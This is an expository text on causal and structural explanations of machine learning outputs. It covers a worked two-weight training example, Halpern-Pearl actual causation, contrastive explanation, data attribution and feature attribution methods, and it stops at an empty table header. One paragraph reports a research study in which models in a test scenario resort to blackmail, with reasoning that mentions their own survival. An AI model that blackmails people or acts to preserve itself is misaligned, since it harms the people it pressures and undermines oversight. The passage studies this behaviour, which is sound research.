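# Structural and causal explanations of machine learning model outputs

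## How data, training and input together determine an output

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer program sets the weights by fitting the function to a collection of examples. The function then turns new inputs into outputs: a photograph into the label "cat", a loan application into a yes or a no, or the start of a sentence into a probability for every word that might come next. Explaining an output means saying why the model gave it. The philosopher Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses "an answer to a why-question" as his working definition of explanation in general.

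A model's output can have several true explanations. Suppose a bank's model turns down an applicant. It does so because her income is low, and also because its weights make income count heavily. The weights are that way because the bank's records held many low earners who defaulted, and because the bank's engineers trained the model to avoid defaults without rewarding it for finding good borrowers whom other banks overlook. These explanations are compatible because they describe different stages of one process, and the easiest way to keep them apart is to write the process down.

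### A model with two weights

Räz breaks supervised learning into a few parts. People sample a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs from some system in the world. A model with adjustable weights computes a function from inputs to outputs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the function fits the data as closely as possible. Large language models get most of their training from plain text, where the "correct output" is just the next word, but this training has the same parts.

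A very small model has all of them too. Its input is a pair of numbers, x1 and x2, and its prediction is

> θ1·x1 + θ2·x2

The weights are θ1 and θ2. A forward pass computes the prediction for one input with the weights held fixed. Here it takes two multiplications and an addition. In a large language model it uses many layers and billions of weights, but it is still arithmetic that goes one way, from input to output.

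The training set has three examples. Example A pairs the input (1,1) with the target 2. Example B is an exact copy of A. Example C pairs the input (0,0) with the target 0.

Training needs a score for how badly the current weights do, and that score is the loss. Squared loss takes the difference between prediction and target for each example, squares it, and adds up the results. On A and B the prediction is θ1 + θ2. On C it is 0 whatever the weights are, which is already correct. So

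> loss = (θ1 + θ2 − 2)² + (θ1 + θ2 − 2)² + 0² = 2(θ1 + θ2 − 2)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss by small repeated moves. At the current weights it computes a slope for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves each weight the opposite way, by the slope times a small number, the step size. In this model both weights have the same slope, 4(θ1 + θ2 − 2). Training starts from θ = (0,0), where the slope is −8. With a step size of 0.05, each weight therefore goes up by 0.4. The next slope is −4.8, so the next increase is 0.24, and so on:

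| Step | θ1 | θ2 | Prediction on (1,1) | Loss | Slope for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.88 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.04 | −2.88 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 1.568 | 0.37 | −1.73 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 1.988 | 0.0003 | −0.05 |

The shortfall on (1,1) shrinks by 40% at every step, and the weights converge to θ = (1,1). The output to explain is the trained model's prediction for (1,0), an input outside the training set. This prediction is 1·1 + 1·0 = 1.

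Any two weights that add up to 2 fit all three training examples perfectly, but different pairs can give different outputs on the new input. The weights (2,0) would give 2, (0,2) would give 0, and (5,−3) would give 5. Since x1 and x2 are equal in every training example, the data do not determine how the 2 is divided between the weights. Training divides it equally because both weights start at 0 and gradient descent moves them by the same amount.

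### The pipeline as two equations

The whole process, for this model or for a very large one, fits in two lines:

> weights = A(data, procedure, seed)
>
> output = f(weights, input)

In the upper line, A(…) stands for the training algorithm (example A never has brackets after it). The procedure is everything, apart from the data, that determines the weights: the architecture (the form of the function), the loss or reward, the optimiser (such as gradient descent with a certain step size), the starting weights, and the order of the examples. The seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, such as the starting weights of a large network. It is strictly part of the procedure, but is written separately because one can change it without changing any deliberate choice. Nothing in the two-weight model is random, so the seed makes no difference there.

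In the lower line, f is the forward pass. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random from the probabilities that the forward pass computes. In that case, it is best to explain a number from before the random pick, such as the log-probability of one particular answer. We call this number the measurement. For the small model, the measurement is the prediction.

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations, where each equation gives one variable's value in terms of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and 0 if it isn't. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat, if it is on the grill, cooks to the level of the flame (1 for rare, 2 for medium, 3 for well done). The knob setting, the gas connection, the igniter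 and the placing of the meat are exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. Gas level, flame and doneness are endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine. If the gas is connected, the knob is set to 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on the grill, the meat comes out well done.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with "flame = 1". The entry's example of doing this physically is pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The meat now comes out rare because it depends on the flame. The gas level stays at 3 and the knob setting doesn't change, because neither depends on the flame. This yields the counterfactual "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare", a statement of what would have happened under an intervention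 that did not take place.

In the training pipeline, data, procedure, seed and input are exogenous, and weights and output are endogenous. This division depends on where the modeller chooses to begin. Räz's scheme also includes the system from which the data are sampled, and someone with a different question might add an equation for how the engineers chose the loss. The pipeline model leaves out background conditions such as the chips and software libraries, whose rounding can differ from machine to machine, just as the grill model leaves out the oxygen in the air.

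The two-weight model is small enough to carry out interventions at every point:

- Change the targets of A and B from 2 to 4 and train again. The weights settle at (2,2), and the output on (1,0) is 2.
- Keep the data and start training from (1,0) instead of (0,0). Both weights rise by 0.5, to (1.5, 0.5), and the output is 1.5.
- Keep the trained model and change the input to (1,1). The output is 2.
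- Write (2,0) over the trained weights. The output on (1,0) is 2.

The last of these, overwriting the weights, is the kerosene case. The weights no longer depend on the data and the training procedure, which are unchanged. Retraining on new targets and overwriting the weights happen to give the same output on (1,0), but the resulting models differ. On (1,1), the retrained model predicts 4 and the overwritten one predicts 2.

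### What counts as an explanation

Many true statements about a model explain nothing, so a standard is needed for what counts as an explanation. The most influential one in this area comes from the philosopher James Woodward. According to Woodward (1997), an explanation shows both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under other conditions, which answers a range of "what if things had been different" questions.

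The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives three conditions for a causal explanation. A true generalisation must relate the cause to the effect and hold under at least some interventions on the cause. The effect must follow from actual values. The generalisation must also give the right effect for other values. "The output is 1 because θ1 is 1, x1 is 1 and x2 is 0" meets these conditions, since the forward pass also gives the output for any other values.

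A standard example of a failed explanation is that a man did not become pregnant because he took birth control pills. Men who take the pills reliably don't become pregnant, but he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either. Example C in the small training set is irrelevant to the output on (1,0) in the same way. Its input is (0,0), so its slope is zero for both weights whatever its target is, and training on it never changes them. Even if its target were 1,000, the output on (1,0) would still be 1.

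Woodward's account also shows why correlation is a poor guide to explanation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, though each predicts the other. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply this account to model outputs: X helps explain the prediction Y if some intervention on X, under suitable background conditions, changes the distribution of Y. They object that many "feature importance" scores only track association, and a feature can be associated with a prediction because something else causes both. They also doubt that raw inputs are the right variables, since a single pixel is rarely a useful cause. They look for causes among features such as "has red wing feathers" or "fluid in the lung", which might be more useful.

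Why a model gave a particular output on one occasion is a narrower question than how it behaves in general. Answering it requires a definition of what makes one event the actual cause of another. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* builds such a definition from structural equations.

Explanations also differ in the range of changes over which they hold. Hooke's law correctly gives the force of a spring for moderate stretches, and it explains the force within that range even though it fails once the spring breaks. Similarly, many explanations of large networks approximate the model near one input or for small changes to the training set, so there is no reason to trust them for large changes.

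### Rerunning the equations, and what it costs

Every equation here is a program, so in principle one can test a counterfactual by running the program again with any argument changed. In most sciences, nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome. A doctor, for example, can't rerun a patient's life without the cigarettes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find this a strange position for a science to be in. Researchers know every weight of the network, their observations are exact, their experiments repeat perfectly, and they can alter any internal value to any precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. Understanding still doesn't follow, because a complete list of the multiplications that led to an output is not yet an account of why it came out that way.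 (For the two-weight model it very nearly is, which is one way in which the small model flatters the subject.)

The lower equation is cheap to rerun, because a forward pass on a changed input costs the same as any other use of the model. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That estimate is based on whichever model provides the performance most cheaply, so the cost of running one particular older model has presumably fallen more slowly.

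Recomputing the upper equation means retraining the model, which is prohibitively expensive for large commercial models even though only the final training run has to be repeated. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs behind its released models. This was roughly a tenth of its spending on computing for research and development; most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and the like. The Chinese company MiniMax spent far less, about $141 million on research computing over a year, of which Denain and Wu attribute 22.6%, or some $32 million, to final runs. Repeating those runs a hundred times would cost over $3 billion. An older estimate from Epoch AI had the hardware and energy cost of the largest final runs growing 2.4-fold a year from 2016, on course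 to pass a billion dollars by 2027.

Measuring the effect of each training example by leaving it out requires retraining the model once per example. Measuring how examples act in combination requires retraining on every subset of the training set, and n examples have 2ⁿ subsets. A thousand examples have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. A large model retrained on identical data with a new seed also generally ends at different weights, so a careful comparison has to average over several seeds. Retraining could measure all these effects in principle, but it takes so much computation that most explanations that trace an output back to training estimate what retraining would have shown.

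### Causal and structural explanations

"The meat on the grill is rare because the flame was low" is a causal explanation in Woodward's sense, because a higher flame would have cooked the meat more.

Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, illustrates structural explanation with a treat stuffed into a hole in a ball. She throws the ball for her dog, and it goes over the lip of a hill and rolls down into a gully. One could explain why the treat is in the gully by tracing every turn of its path through the air and along the ground, or by saying that it was inside the ball and the ball rolled downhill. Haslanger prefers the shorter explanation, and not just because it's easier. It would still be right if she had thrown the ball higher or with a spin, if the wind had been stronger, or if the ball had been made of another material, whereas the longer explanation holds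 only for that one throw. However, being part of something does not always explain where a thing ends up. If she had thrown a loose handful of treats, the fact that this treat belonged to the handful would explain almost nothing, because the other treats would not constrain where it went.

The two-weight model behaves somewhat like the ball. The table above used a step size of 0.05, but from the same start, any step size above 0 and below 0.25 leads to θ = (1,1). With a step size of 0.125, the weights get there in a single step. With 0.2, they overshoot and oscillate around (1,1) before settling. The step-by-step history depends on the step size, but the trained model's output on (1,0) is 1 in every case.

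Philosophers disagree about whether structural explanations are distinct from causal ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a population's ratio of males to females, which tends to the same equilibrium whichever conceptions lead there. It reports that Sober counts such explanations as non-causal because they trace no particular path to the outcome. Interventionists reply that the equilibrium depends on how much parents must invest in each sex, and that whatever it depends on is a cause. Ross (2021), in *What is social structural explanation?*, similarly treats structure as a causal constraint. In Haslanger's own example, the treat would very likely not have reached the gully had she put it in a cube. That answers a "what if" question, which gives the causal view some support. Whichever view is right, the two kinds of explanation differ in practice for model outputs.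 A causal explanation identifies something whose change would have changed the output, while a structural one identifies an arrangement that yields the output across many different runs. Evidence from one run is rarely enough to support a structural explanation.

### Which question goes with which method

Methods for explaining outputs developed in separate research communities. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare three families of these methods in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Data attribution does the same for each training example, and component attribution for each internal part of the model, such as a neuron or a layer. They argue that all three families rely on the same three techniques. The first is to change something and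 observe the effect on the output, for example by greying out a patch of a photograph, retraining without one training example, or copying an internal value from one run of the model into another, which is called activation patching. The second uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a small change without making it. The third fits a simple linear model to the results of many changes and uses its coefficients as the scores.

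Zhang and colleagues concede that some methods fit none of these categories, and that researchers in each field have good reasons to keep comparing their methods with others in the same field. The parallel between the categories is still useful because they often share weaknesses. For example, scores in every category can vary with the random seed.

In the pipeline equations, feature and component attribution need only f, so anyone who has the model can test a score by changing the feature or component and running the model again. Data attribution depends on A(…), so the same kind of test requires retraining the model. The families can also explain the same output differently. Zhang and colleagues describe a model whose feature scores show no reliance on a sensitive attribute, although some of its neurons encode a biased pattern.

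Explaining an output by a model's internals also requires deciding what counts as a part. In the two-weight model, the obvious candidates are the products θ1·x1 and θ2·x2. A large network has no such obvious parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue against assuming that there is one correct way to divide it. In their view, a division is good to the extent that it helps people understand, predict and intervene, which may vary with the purpose.

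None of the three families assigns scores to the training procedure or to the constraints that hold across runs. Both have a row in the table below, which uses the output 1 on the input (1,0) as its example.

| Subject | A question about the output 1 | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What would the output be if x1 or x2 were different? | Feature attribution; search for input changes that alter the output |
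| Internals | What would it be if the product θ1·x1 had another value inside the model? | Activation patching and other interventions on internal values |
| Examples | What would it be without example A, or with another target for it? | Retraining on altered data, or estimates of the result |
| Procedure | What would it be from other starting weights, or with another loss? | Retraining with one choice changed; mathematical analysis of the optimiser |
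| Constraints | Why is it 1 for every step size below 0.25? | Proof, or comparison of many runs, to find what they have in common |

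## Stating what is to be explained, and compared with what

Each question in the table above is about one number, the output 1 on the input (1,0). With a large model, the person asking has to choose which number to explain, and two reasonable choices can lead to different explanations of what looks like the same output. They also have to choose what to compare that number with, and whether to ask about their particular model or about the models this kind of training usually produces.

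### Choosing the measurement

A measurement takes a trained model and returns one number. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on estimating the effects of training examples, give the model's loss on one test input as an example. For a classifier, people often prefer a number closer to the output itself. The classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities:

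> log-probability of "cat" = score of "cat" − log(sum of e^score over all classes)

The probability a classifier assigns to "cat" depends on every class's score. Part of a photograph can make "cat" more probable by lowering the score of "dog", and an explanation of the raw "cat" score would not show this effect.

Probabilities also change little near 0 and 1, even when the odds change a lot. Suppose that greying out the whiskers lowers the probability of "cat" from 99.9% to 99%. That is a drop of less than one percentage point, but the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1, so the whiskers look negligible when measured by probability and important when measured by odds.

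Another option is the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers. The long sum is the same for both, so it cancels and leaves the difference between two raw scores, where anything that raises both scores equally has no effect. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies this idea to a language model that has predicted "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". Ordinary methods for scoring the input words usually give the top score to the word just before the prediction, which isn't very informative. Asking why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", or instead of "walking", gives more specific answers. One would expect "dog" to raise the score of "barking" relative to "crying", and "stop" to raise it relative to "walking".

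Stating what is to be explained takes more care when the text is sampled. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and because sampling is random, the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, running each prompt 100 times. They then studied eight prompts on which the answers varied. On average, the model said yes 46.3% of the time. A no in any one run is partly due to random sampling, so Macar and colleagues explain the probability of a yes instead. They measure a sentence's effect by how much that probability changes once the model has written it. For example, sentences that described the candidate as overqualified lowered it.

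A single text can also mislead a reader about the reason for an output. In a test scenario where models resort to blackmail, their reasoning sometimes includes remarks about their own survival, which someone with only one transcript could easily take for the motive. Macar and colleagues removed such sentences from the reasoning of four models and had the models write the rest again, repeating this until the idea stopped reappearing. This barely changed the distribution of outcomes. Sentences in which a model planned the blackmail had more effect.

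### Why this output rather than another

When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, takes the story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel and argues that why-questions generally compare what happened with an alternative, which often goes unstated. People tend to ask "why?" when they expected something else. The comparison also shortens the explanation, which can leave out every cause that the two outcomes share.

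Miller illustrates this with a program that identifies small animals from a table of features. Bees and flies both have six legs and five compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The program answers "unknown" for any combination that isn't in the table, so all of the bee's features are causes of the output "bee". But only the stinger and the number of wings explain why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly".

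This follows the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition, under which an explanation should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of what didn't. Miller formalizes this rule by defining a contrastive cause as a pair, such as "four wings, two wings". The first member helps to cause the actual output, the second would help to cause the alternative in some hypothetical situation, and the two must differ. Replacing the first with the second does not always produce the alternative. If the bee had two wings but kept its stinger, the program would output "unknown".

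Dennis Temple objected that the contrast adds nothing, because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a longer fact. Lipton replied that the longer fact requires much more explanation. For example, a person who can see only the wings can explain why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", but not everything that made it answer "bee". Lipton's reply seems right for model outputs, since the difference between two scores can have different causes from either score.

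The comparison can also be with something that really happened. Miller calls "why this output here, but that one there?" a bi-factual question, and notes that the two cases may involve different inputs or different versions of a model. In one study he cites, some doctors using an AI system for diagnosis wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, who might have had other diagnoses. One could ask why the two-weight model's output was 1 after one training run but 1.5 after the run that started from (1,0). Both runs used the same data, so the data can't explain the difference, but the starting weights can.

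Asking why a model predicted something is also ambiguous about which causes are meant. *Two Types of Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Ray, 2022) distinguishes causes in the features that a model uses from causes in the world that make those features predictive. Suppose that a model forecasts rain from a barometer reading. The low reading causes the forecast, and falling air pressure explains why low readings go with rain. Forcing the needle down would change the forecast but not the weather. An engineer checking the model needs the first kind of explanation, and someone learning about weather needs the second. Methods that change the input and rerun the model supply only the first kind.

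### One model or the average of a recipe

Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) separates general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about particular events, such as "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer". A question about a bank's model can likewise be general, such as why it tends to turn down low earners, or about a particular event, such as why it turned down one applicant.

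When an explanation cites training data, the tendency it explains may belong to a whole training recipe, which can produce many different models. Suppose the random seed sets the two-weight model's starting weights to (0,0) half the time and (2,0) the other half. The weights (2,0) already fit every example, so training never changes them. The table gives the model's output on the input (1,0).

| Starting weights | Output with A and B | Output without A and B | Effect of A and B |
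|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A and B raise the output by 1 in one model and have no effect in the other, so the average increase of 0.5 is not correct for either model.

Now suppose that someone tries to predict the output from the training data alone, without knowing the seed. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

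> average of (prediction − output)² = (prediction − average output)² + average of (output − average output)²

This follows from writing the error as (prediction − average output) + (average output − output) and squaring it. The cross term vanishes because the second bracket averages to zero over seeds. The first squared term is reducible, since a better prediction shrinks it. The second is the variance from training randomness, which no account of the data can remove because the data are the same in every run. In the example, a prediction of 1.7 has a reducible error of 0.2² = 0.04 and an irreducible error of 0.25, for a total of 0.29. The best possible prediction, 1.5, still has an expected error of 0.25.

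Fixing the seed, the data order and every other source of randomness makes the irreducible part zero. The question is then how this particular model would have differed if trained on different data, and it has an exact answer. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. They point out that someone who can answer this question well can also answer the one about the recipe, by averaging over seeds. The reverse isn't true, as the 0.5 in the table shows.

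A single run can therefore be a poor guide to the recipe. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common methods for scoring training examples give inconsistent results when only the order of the data changes. Averaging over runs can also miss changes in how much the outputs vary. In the table, removing A and B lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, but it also raises the variance from 0.25 to 1 because the two possible outputs are further apart. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose measuring how an example changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In a small regression experiment, they found that removing one example moved the average most, while removing another changed the distribution most, shifting the average only modestly but making the output much less certain.

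Which question to ask depends on what the answer is for. An applicant contesting a refusal cares about the model that produced it. An engineer deciding whether to leave a dataset out of the next training run doesn't know which model that run will produce, so the average and the spread across possible models are more useful.

### When something counts as a cause

The usual legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test works well unless two causes were each enough to produce the outcome.

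If the model that starts at (0,0) is trained without example A, then B, a copy of A, still brings the weights to (1,1), only more slowly, and the output on (1,0) is still 1. The same is true without B. Without both, only C is left, and its slope is always zero, so the weights stay at (0,0) and the output is 0. This is a case of overdetermination, in which neither A nor B is a cause under the but-for test, though together they make the whole difference. A fact that appears on a thousand web pages may be in the same position, with no single page making a difference to a language model's answer.

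Halpern and Pearl designed their definition of an actual cause to handle such cases. Let a be 1 if example A is in the training set and 0 if it isn't, and let b do the same for B. The output is then 1 if a or b is 1, and otherwise 0. (Their definition allows only endogenous variables as causes, so a and b need equations here. They can simply copy the choices of whoever put the dataset together.) The original version has these clauses:

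- AC1: The cause and the effect both actually occurred.
- AC2(a): For some choice of values for some of the other variables, changing the candidate cause makes the effect disappear. The chosen values need not be the actual ones.
- AC2(b): With the candidate at its actual value and the other variables at those chosen values, the effect still occurs. It must also occur when any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
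- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire, but "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" doesn't count as a cause.

Example A is a cause of the output. It was in the training set and the output was 1, so AC1 holds. With b set to 0, changing a to 0 makes the output 0, as AC2(a) requires, and leaving a at 1 keeps the output at 1, as AC2(b) requires. AC3 holds because A is a single example and can't be reduced to a smaller cause. By symmetry, B is also a cause by itself. C is not a cause, because removing it never changes the output, whatever the values of a and b.

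AC2(a) allows variables to be set to values they didn't actually take, which can make irrelevant events count as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, one man loads another's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots the prisoner dead. The original definition makes loading the unused gun a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. Halpern and Pearl blocked this case in 2005 by requiring AC2(b) to hold even when only some of the chosen values are in force, but other counterexamples followed. In a 17–2 vote between two candidates, the 2005 version counts only the 17 winning votes as causes of the victory. If there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, it counts the two losing votes as causes too.

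Halpern's modified definition of 2015 is simpler. AC1 and AC3 stay the same, but AC2 allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values. AC2(b) then always holds, so the definition omits it. With b held at its actual value of 1, changing a to 0 leaves the output at 1, so A is not a cause, and neither is B. Only changing both to 0 makes the output 0, so the cause is "A and B were both in the training set". Halpern calls A and B parts of a cause, and proves that any such part counts as a cause under both earlier versions.

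The two verdicts suit different purposes. Someone who wants to get rid of the output needs to know that both A and B must be removed. Someone who wants to credit the contributors of the data may care more that each example was enough by itself to produce the output.

Both verdicts depend on which variables are in the model. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a cause under the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter. Her throw is therefore a cause, and no similar argument works for Billy's.

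Training can work the same way. Suppose the optimiser takes one example at a time, with a step size of 0.25. Example A comes first, and its update moves the weights from (0,0) to (1,1). The slope of the loss on B is then zero, so B changes nothing. If we remove A while holding B's update at zero, the output stays at 0, so A is a cause and B isn't, although the two examples are identical.

In the original run, A and B each supply half of every update. If we include their updates as variables, we can hold B's updates at their actual values while removing A. The weights then end at (0.5, 0.5) and the output is 0.5, so A is a cause of the output being 1 even under the modified definition. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure and considers this a strength of the definition, because anyone who puts the mechanism into the causal model presumably cares about it. But the claim "this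 example caused that output" is then incomplete until one says which variables the causal model contains.

Halpern also admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and he defends the modified version by how well it handles examples. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) criticises this approach, objecting that Halpern gives no argument for why AC2(b) captures what it means for a cause to be sufficient. It prefers a neglected, stricter clause, which requires the effect to follow whatever values the set-aside variables take. Example A also meets this clause, because when a is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is.

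### What the asker already knows

A cause doesn't explain anything to a person who already knows about it. Halpern and Pearl take an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer and worked with asbestos for years. If someone asking why he has cancer doesn't know about his job, the job is the explanation. If she knows about the job but not that asbestos causes cancer, that causal link is the explanation.

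To make this precise, they list the situations that the asker considers possible. A fact explains an output if it meets four conditions:

- EX1: The output occurs in all of those situations, since she takes it as given.
- EX2: Wherever the fact is true, it is enough to count as a cause under AC1 and AC2.
- EX3: It contains nothing superfluous.
- EX4: As far as she knows, it could be true or false.

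Suppose she knows the output is 1 and how the training worked, but not whether the dataset contained A, B or both. Then "A was in the dataset" and "B was in the dataset" each explain the output. Halpern and Pearl reach the same result for two arsonists when either one's match alone would have burned down the forest.

An explanation can also be partial. In their example, Victoria has a tan and has been to the Canary Islands. If the probability that it was sunny there is 0.9, her holiday is a partial explanation of the tan, with a "goodness" of 0.9. The random seed can make an explanation partial in the same way. If training is equally likely to have started from (0,0) or (2,0), then A's presence is a partial explanation of why the output is at least 1, with a goodness of only 0.5, because starting from (2,0) would have given an output of 2 without any training.

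Halpern later changed this definition too. In the later version, an explanation must guarantee the output in every situation the asker considers possible, but it need only be part of an actual cause, in the modified sense. "A was in the dataset" therefore still counts as an explanation, although A is no longer a cause by itself. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern 2024) applies this version to image labelling. The later version also drops the requirement that the explanation be new to the asker. Suppose she has read the whole training set and knows that it contains both A and B. A's presence still explains the output to her under the later version, whereas nothing in the data does under the earlier one. The earlier result seems closer to what she would say herself. She may still not know why the output is 1 rather than some other number, and for that she needs to know about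 the training procedure.

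## Scoring the contribution of each input feature

Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income, for its contribution to the prediction. This is easy for a linear model. If the prediction is 2·x1 + 3·x2, raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 2, whatever x2 is. But if the prediction is x1·x2, the same change adds 1 when x2 is 1 and nothing when x2 is 0. The score for x1 then depends on what we assume about x2, and the main methods differ mostly in that assumption.

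### Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the product x1·x2 at the input (1,1), where the output is 1, to show how two sets of scores can disagree without either being wrong.

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output in each feature:

> score of feature i = ∂f/∂xi, computed at the actual input

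A feature's gradient score measures how fast the output would rise if that feature rose slightly while all the others kept their actual values. For the function x1·x2, the slope with respect to x1 is x2 and the slope with respect to x2 is x1, so both features score 1 at the input (1, 1). A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.

A gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

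LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes larger changes. It removes random sets of features, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a linear formula to the results:

> g(z) = w0 + w1·z1 + w2·z2 + …

Here zi is 1 if feature i is still there and 0 if it isn't. The coefficients w1, w2 and so on are the scores. LIME chooses them to minimise

> sum over z of π(z)·(f(altered input) − g(z))² + penalty

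where π(z) gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, and the penalty favours formulas with few features. Suppose that removing a feature of x1·x2 means setting it to 0, and leave out the penalty. The output is 1 with both features present and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations have equal weight, the best formula is −0.25 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2, with scores (0.5, 0.5). If the combination with both features removed has no weight, z1 + z2 − 1 fits the other three exactly, and the scores are (1, 1). So the choice of π can double the scores.

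Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a baseline input x′ and adds up the slopes on the way to the actual input x:

> score of feature i = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

All the features move together along a straight line. On the way from (0,0) to (1,1), both features of x1·x2 equal α, so each slope is also α. Each slope averages 0.5, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). From the baseline (1,0), only x2 changes, and the scores are (0, 1). The scores depend on the baseline because they explain why the output is 1 rather than its value at the baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline. With this baseline, a black pixel has xi − x′i = 0 and always scores 0, even if the model uses it to recognise a black cat.

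Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Add the features one at a time in a random order, and record how much v changes when feature i joins. The average over all orders is the Shapley value, which for d features is

> score of feature i = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

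For x1·x2 with absent features set to 0, whichever feature joins second brings the whole increase, so each scores 0.5 on average.

An exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the approximations known as SHAP. One of them, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression without the penalty and with a particular weighting. A combination that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

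> π(z) = (d − 1) / [ (number of sets of size k) · k · (d − k) ]

The weight KernelSHAP gives to a combination of k of the d features is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the formula to match the model exactly with no features and with all of them. If the fit includes every combination, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP samples some of the combinations.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on x1·x2, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes (1, 0), giving x1 all the credit because it is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) because the minimum stays at 0 until both features have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

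### The axioms

How could one tell which scores are right? Sundararajan and colleagues tried to find an experiment and gave up. When scores look odd, the fault may lie with the method, with the model, or with the unnatural inputs used for the test, and no experiment they could think of separated these. They turned to axioms instead, properties that any reasonable method should have. Four of them matter most:

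- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline's output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this is what gives the size and sign of a score a meaning.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the case of several models that vote on an answer.
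- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.
- Null feature: a feature that never affects the output scores 0.

| Method | The other features | Scores for x1·x2 at (1,1), compared with (0,0) | Complete? | Linear, symmetric, null feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
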